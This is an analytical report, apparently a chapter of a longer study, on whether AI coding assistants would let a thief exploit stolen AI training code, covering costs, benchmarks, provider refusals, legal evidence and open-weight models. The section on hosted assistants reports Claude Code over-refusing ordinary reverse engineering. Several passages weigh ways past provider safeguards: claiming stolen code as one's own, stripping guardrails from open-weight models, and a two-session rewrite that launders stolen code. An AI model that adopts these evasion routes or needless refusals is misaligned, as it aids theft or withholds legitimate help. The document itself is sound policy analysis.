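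An assistant could estimate these frequencies from the owner's incident records, if the thief has them. But engineers are more likely to write up the alarms that led to a stop than the ones they checked and dismissed, and an estimate needs both.

Software that predicts failures from a training run's measurements is not yet good enough to decide alone whether to stop it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested several monitors on 300 runs, 100 of which failed. Excluding a simple threshold that overlapped with the researchers' definition of failure, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. It used boosted trees, a standard statistical method, rather than a language model. Stopping at every alarm would have saved an average of 20% of each failed run's budget but cut off 17% of each healthy run's. That is about 20 full budgets saved from the 100 failed runs and 34 cut off from the 200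 healthy ones. A developer can resume a healthy run from its checkpoint, but only after working out that the alarm was false.

Changing the code during a run is also risky. According to *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), engineers test changes at small scale first, add them to the main run at checkpoints or restarts, and roll back if performance gets worse. Some faults appear only at full scale, and reproducing them can take the entire cluster. A company with only one cluster then has to stop training until it finds the bug.

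### What developers say assistants do

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026), the Codex team used early versions of the model to "debug its own training, manage its own deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations". OpenAI also says the research team used Codex to "monitor and debug the training run for this release", track patterns during training, propose fixes and build tools that helped researchers compare the model's behaviour with that of earlier models.

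OpenAI doesn't say how many faults Codex found, how often it was wrong or who decided what to do about them. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines about Codex building itself an overstatement, because other software companies already used AI for similar jobs. The claim is still relevant to theft, since debugging a training run is a large part of operating one, but it doesn't show that Codex could have done the work without OpenAI's engineers.

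MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, says its model M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of the workflow when its reinforcement-learning team runs an experiment. According to the company, an agent watches the experiment's progress, reads the logs, analyses the metrics, fixes code and runs quick tests, and people step in for critical decisions. *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* says researchers define the experiment first. MiniMax sells the model and doesn't explain how it measured the 30% to 50% share.

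Zhou and colleagues are testing agents that combine ARGUS's findings with records of past faults and write a diagnosis. Early experience suggests this cuts the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes. But they say that getting from detection to a confirmed cause "relies on engineer expertise".

If MiniMax's figure applied to the invented example, assistants would save 9 to 15 of the 30 engineer-months of operating work. The total work of exploitation would fall from 44 engineer-months to between 29 and 35. MiniMax's figure, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on AI research, probably overstates the savings an outsider would get. Reinforcement learning experiments may also be quite different from a pretraining run on tens of thousands of GPUs.

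### Tests of fault-finding agents

The public tests of agents at this kind of diagnosis use ordinary cloud services, such as a simulated online shop, rather than training clusters. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) is the more realistic of two recent tests because it lets the agent investigate each of its 754 cases by querying a saved snapshot of the faulty system with normal diagnostic tools. The best of eleven models identified the fault in 78% of cases on one system and 68% on another. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33% of cases on the first system and 29% on the second.

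*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could identify the causes of incidents and suggest remedies from written reports. The models often gave vague answers or invented plausible causes, largely because the reports contained too little context. In one case, a model blamed failed file uploads on a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, when the cause was a configuration change in a system that distributes traffic. This suggests that a thief may have trouble learning operations from reports alone, though a thief with a running cluster could also check each guess against it.

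Conventional software can do very well at the narrower task of finding the server that made a training job hang. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 such failures, and their diagnostic tool found the right server in 97.8% of cases. The tool maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one causing the delay. A thief could steal and run this tool without an AI assistant.

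A wrong diagnosis also matters less for some faults than for others. If an agent blames the wrong server for a slow run, engineers replace that server, see no improvement and try the next suspect. ByteDance's software works on the same principle, removing a whole group of suspicious machines rather than spending time finding the faulty one. With silent corruption, a run can look healthy after engineers remove the wrong machine, so a wrong diagnosis may leave the fault in place for days.

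### Whether records can replace operators

Some people think operating skill is the main remaining barrier once assistants can read and port code. On this view, engineers learn it by being on duty during large runs, and it spreads when they change jobs. The evidence above partly supports this, especially the GPT-4.5 team's habit of investigating faults that others might have dismissed. Meta's paper on 100,000 GPUs also lists two authors affiliated with other AI companies, who presumably know things about Meta's runs that aren't in the paper.

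The opposing view is that much of this skill is already in text, and an assistant can read all of it. *Resources* (2024), part of the online handbook ML Engineering, lists public logbooks and describes them as one of the best sources for learning to deal with unstable training. Foreman (2026) teaches the subject openly at Argonne National Laboratory in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, and spends about an hour of the session on keeping a run going to the end. OpenAI also seems to need fewer people as its software improves. According to Weights & Biases, after the work on GPT-4.5 the company could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people than before.

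A stolen repository would usually contain the checkpoint and restart code, launch scripts, settings for past runs, alarm rules and diagnostic tools. The change history would show when each setting changed, and sometimes why. The repository may also include logbooks, as it did for OPT, and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for staff on duty), but many companies keep these in a separate documentation system.

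Measurements from past runs are normally stored outside the codebase. ByteDance keeps changes made during a run in a database, and Tencent sends its timings to dedicated storage. At 10,000 GPUs, ARGUS produces about 2.7 gigabytes of compressed measurements a minute, so TeamPCP's five-gigabyte Mistral archive would hold less than two minutes of these measurements. A thief would also lack most of the chat messages in which engineers argued about what a strange loss curve meant.

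The records seem likely to replace a good part of the routine work, where software already does most of the diagnosis. They help less with ambiguous signals, and records from the owner's data centre cannot identify which of the thief's own machines are faulty. Knowing which seven machines caused Meta's numerical errors, for example, was useful only at Meta. If the thief's chips differed from the owner's, many of the recorded thresholds and symptoms would also no longer apply. The thief would build up new records over time, but would suffer the consequences of early mistakes.

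### Chips, power, data and money

AI coding assistants don't supply the chips, electricity, training data or money to repeat failed runs. Running Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs for 54 days takes about 21 million GPU-hours, which would cost $42 million at $2 each, not counting failed attempts. At a rated maximum of 700 watts each, the chips alone could draw over 11 megawatts. Frontier runs have grown since then, and Epoch AI cites a projection that training will cost more than $1 billion per model by 2027.

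The code for filtering and mixing data is usually in the repository, but the data isn't. The runs that Salpekar and colleagues describe use trillions of tokens, which would take up several terabytes. A thief could collect public text and run the stolen filters on it, but would still lack any data the owner had bought or paid people to write.

Failed runs are expensive even for experienced teams. In one 4,096-GPU job at Tencent, slowdowns that triggered no error wasted about 23,800 GPU-hours, 7% of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, this cost less than $50,000, but wasting 7% of a $1 billion run would cost $70 million. At the same price, an operator who notices a problem a day late on 100,000 GPUs has spent $4.8 million on training that may be worthless.

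These costs also limit who would benefit from help running a cluster. A company that already runs 100,000 GPUs has engineers who know how, and a group with 2,000 has few enough failures to manage without much experience. Stolen runbooks and an assistant to interpret them would most help a thief that has recently bought a large cluster and hasn't yet learned to run it, such as a newly funded company or a state programme.

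## Whether a thief can use the best assistants

The most capable coding assistants are hosted services, so they send the text of every file they read to their maker's servers. A thief who uses one on a stolen repository therefore shows the code to a company that may refuse the work, record it or report it.

### What Claude Code began to refuse

Around 27 October 2026, users noticed that Claude Code wouldn't build copies of existing video games. On 30 October Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions for the model Opus 5.5. *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that they steer the model away from "recreating someone else's specific game" because using Claude to infringe intellectual property violates Anthropic's usage policy. Osmani said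 that original games, and games built from the user's own designs, should still work.

His statement covered only games, but developers also complained that Claude Code was refusing ordinary reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, ran into a refusal while checking software he was developing, but could continue after switching to the older Opus 4.8. Several such refusals appear to come from separate safeguards against cyberattacks, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash*. There is no sign that Anthropic decided to ban reverse engineering in general, and approved organisations can get fuller access through its Cyber Verification Program.

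Anthropic soon loosened the game rule, which had also blocked people who mentioned a game only to describe what they wanted. Since version 2.1.317, a user who asks for a copy should get an offer to build something similar instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

One complaint suggests that such a rule depends heavily on what the user says. The operator of Conflict Simulations, which makes digital versions of board wargames for individual customers, said Claude Code kept working on these projects after the rule appeared. It began refusing only when the developer asked whether the rule applied, and new sessions still worked with the same code. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* noted that the developer first called the projects licensed, then admitted that the games' publishers hadn't authorised them. Anthropic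 hasn't described a formal way to check such claims. A thief would have no reason to ask about the rule and could say that the code was his own.

### Screening for stolen code

No provider seems to have announced a check for stolen source code. One would be hard to build, because companies send their private code to assistants every day, and a thief would ask many of the same questions as a new employee, such as what the repository does and how to get it running.

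Owners could give providers fingerprints of their files, short strings computed from the contents, to compare with what users upload. But changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint, and an AI developer whose code was stolen would have to rely on competitors to check uploads to their assistants. It could more easily compare uploads to its own assistant with its own repository. A thief would therefore take a bigger risk by opening Anthropic's code in Claude Code than by opening Mistral's there.

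Providers do look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to harvest Claude's answers and train their own models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026). If Anthropic is right, it can find large-scale abuse, but only after people in a country where it doesn't offer its models have opened thousands of accounts. Exploiting one repository might take only a handful of accounts, and the work would look like ordinary programming.

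### Chat records as evidence

Conversations with an assistant can also turn up in court. *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* (Varona, 2026) describes a complaint that Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, filed in New York state court on 10 November. Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a rival startup, Rumor, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took Dorsia's confidential information. These are one side's allegations, and they concern planning a departure rather than exploiting code.

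Because Dorsia paid for the account, it could probably get the conversations without Anthropic's help. An outside thief would use his own account, and the victim would have to suspect him before it could ask a court for the records. So chat records are more useful for proving a theft than for discovering one.

Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that each side in a lawsuit can request the other's prompts and the assistant's answers, which may show what a person knew and intended. A conversation in which someone asks a chatbot for legal advice may not be private either. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege didn't cover documents a criminal defendant had created with a public AI tool, even though he later shared them with his lawyer.

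Chat records can also weaken the owner's case. In the Trinidad case, a judge dismissed a woman's trade-secret claim because she had developed her ideas in a public AI tool, whose provider had no duty to keep them confidential. A thief's lawyers could try the same argument against a company whose engineers paste code into personal accounts. The court didn't consider business accounts with confidentiality terms.

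### Running an open-weight model instead

A thief can avoid leaving records with an outside company by downloading an open-weight model and running it on his own machines. The code never leaves them, and users can remove the model's guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came under attack in 2026, closed models refused to help with its defence, so it took the same route with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

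Such models can already do difficult work in large programs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The model had to infer each flaw from the change that fixed it. Firefox is open source, though, so the model may have seen much of its code in training.

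Running one of the strongest open-weight models takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a story about a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, eight chips cost about $29,000 a month and 64 cost about $230,000.

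A small criminal group might have to settle for a weaker model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. But anyone who wants to train a frontier model with stolen code needs thousands of chips anyway, and could use 64 of them to run an assistant that analyzes the code.

### How far open-weight models trail

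In May, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months.

The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since a closed model first scored at least as well on a fixed index. By this measure, most open-weight models were two to six months behind at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a short digest of another Japanese site's report. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude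 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag is longer for cyber tasks, at six to seven months according to an October estimate by Epoch AI. These tasks often involve finding faults in unfamiliar code, so the estimate may be a better guide to a thief's work than a general index. Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

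An open-weight model that trails the best models by only months can still do much worse on hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the open-weight GLM-5.2 came within about four points of Claude Opus 4.8. On version 3.0, the same model completed 5.1% of tasks in Claude Code, while Fable 5 completed 33.8%. The difference would matter little to a thief with easy jobs, but the open-weight model might almost always fail at a difficult port.

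### What the delay costs a thief

METR rates a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so when the best closed model can handle ten-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 5.7 hours (10 × 2^−0.8). The thief's engineers would have to split the work into smaller pieces and check it more often.

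Sumner's agents did the Bun port in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the later Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. If that index reflects skill at porting, a thief could have tried something similar in private about six months after Sumner.

In the earlier invented example, exploitation takes 100 engineer-months without assistants. Suppose the best hosted assistant cuts the work of reading, running and porting the code to a fifth, and an open-weight model cuts it to either a quarter or a half.

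| Assistant | First three jobs | Operating | Total (engineer-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Best hosted model | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Open-weight model, slightly weaker | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 |
| Open-weight model, much weaker | 35 | 30 | 65 |

Using the open-weight model instead of the hosted assistant takes the thief 3.5 more engineer-months in one case and 21 more in the other, which comes to $87,500 and $525,000 at $300,000 a year per engineer. If getting caught would cost the thief $10 million, the hosted assistant is worth using only if it raises the chance of discovery by less than about 0.9 percentage points in the first case or 5 in the second. A careful thief would probably choose the open-weight model. Restrictions by providers therefore can't raise the thief's costs by much more than this extra labor cost, plus whatever the hardware costs beyond the hosted service's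 fees.

A thief could lose more by waiting for a better open-weight model than by using a weak one. In the earlier example, the owner's methods become obsolete in six months and a thief needs four to get the code working. If a weaker model increases that to five, the thief still has a month to use the code. A thief who waits four months for a better model and then works for four finishes two months after the methods become obsolete.

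### Why an AI rewrite is not a clean-room rewrite

A clean-room rewrite normally takes two groups. One describes the original program, and the other writes the new version without seeing the original code, so it can show that it didn't copy. If a model reads the stolen files and then writes the new version, there is no such separation. The same problem arises if the person directing the model has studied the code, as Sigrid Jin had before he published Claw Code.

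Under US copyright law, translating a program into another programming language can create a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may authorise. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, explains that this depends on whether the translation carries over protectable expression, which can sometimes include a program's structure as well as its exact text. Copyright doesn't cover ideas or functions. Freire treats Jin's Python version as a translation of the entire codebase, but it was mostly an inventory, so Anthropic might have little claim to it. A file-by-file port like Bun's would be a much clearer case of a derivative work if somebody made it from stolen code.

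A thief could imitate the two groups by having one AI session describe the stolen code and a fresh session write a program from the description. This might defeat a copyright claim if the description contains only ideas and functions and the second model didn't see the original in training. It wouldn't defeat a trade-secret claim, because trade-secret law protects the information itself. An attorney writing in the National Law Review defines a trade secret as information, including methods and code, that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone who knows that a trade secret was obtained improperly breaks the law by using it without consent.

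The hypothetical training code limits gradient clipping to 0.3 for the first 5,000 steps. Copyright is unlikely to protect that setting, but it could be part of a trade secret, and the first session's description would pass it on to the second session.

Copyright may also protect less of an AI developer's code than of other companies' code, because it covers only what humans contributed. A model reportedly wrote 90% of Claude Code, so Anthropic's copyright claim probably rests on choices its engineers made, such as how to select and arrange the parts. The attorney's definition of a trade secret does not require a human author, but federal trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, so a rival that works out a product's methods from the outside is generally safe from a trade-secret claim.

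### Proving that a rival used the code

An owner who suspects a rival of using its code has to find evidence, and in ordinary cases some of it is visible from outside. Autodesk, which makes design software, pointed to identical bugs and oddities in a competitor's product, according to an article on Mondaq. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won a preliminary injunction in 2019 against AllRide, a rival it accused of using its code. AllRide had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, which WeRide's expert called impossible without the code. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide.

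Stolen training code would leave few such signs. Customers see only the finished model, and an improvement could come from a stolen technique, a published technique, or more computing power. Even the people who build these models often can't trace an ability to its cause.

Coding assistants probably weaken the older kinds of evidence too. A rewrite can remove the telltale bugs, although a faithful port might preserve them. Speed is also less suspicious now that agents can port half a million lines in 11 days, so a court might no longer accept that ten weeks is impossibly fast.

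Owners may then have to rely on messages from people with inside knowledge. The software company Runlayer (2026) says it learned of an alleged copy of its product when an employee at Rippling, the accused company, texted Runlayer's chief executive about a project to build "essentially a clone". Apple's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, filed in July, also draws on private messages, including one in which a former Apple engineer allegedly joked that he could still reach its network storage. xAI had no comparable evidence in its case against OpenAI. After that case failed, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026). An owner who sues on suspicion alone therefore risks paying both sides' legal fees.

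A thief who replaces engineers with agents has fewer employees who might alert the victim. But the agents may keep logs of the files they read, and those logs could be better evidence than an engineer's memory if a case reaches discovery.

### Foreign states

Lawsuits and prison sentences do little to deter a foreign government, whose officials and laboratories may be beyond the reach of the owner's courts. Such a government would also have a strong reason not to show stolen code to an American provider, since that could reveal the theft. China is especially well placed to avoid American providers because its companies make nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models. A Chinese state programme might even get to use a model before its public release, which would shorten the delay.

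The political measures available to the US government are poorly suited to this problem. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models to copy them, and suggested sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Such a ban wouldn't affect a Chinese laboratory using its own model to read stolen code.
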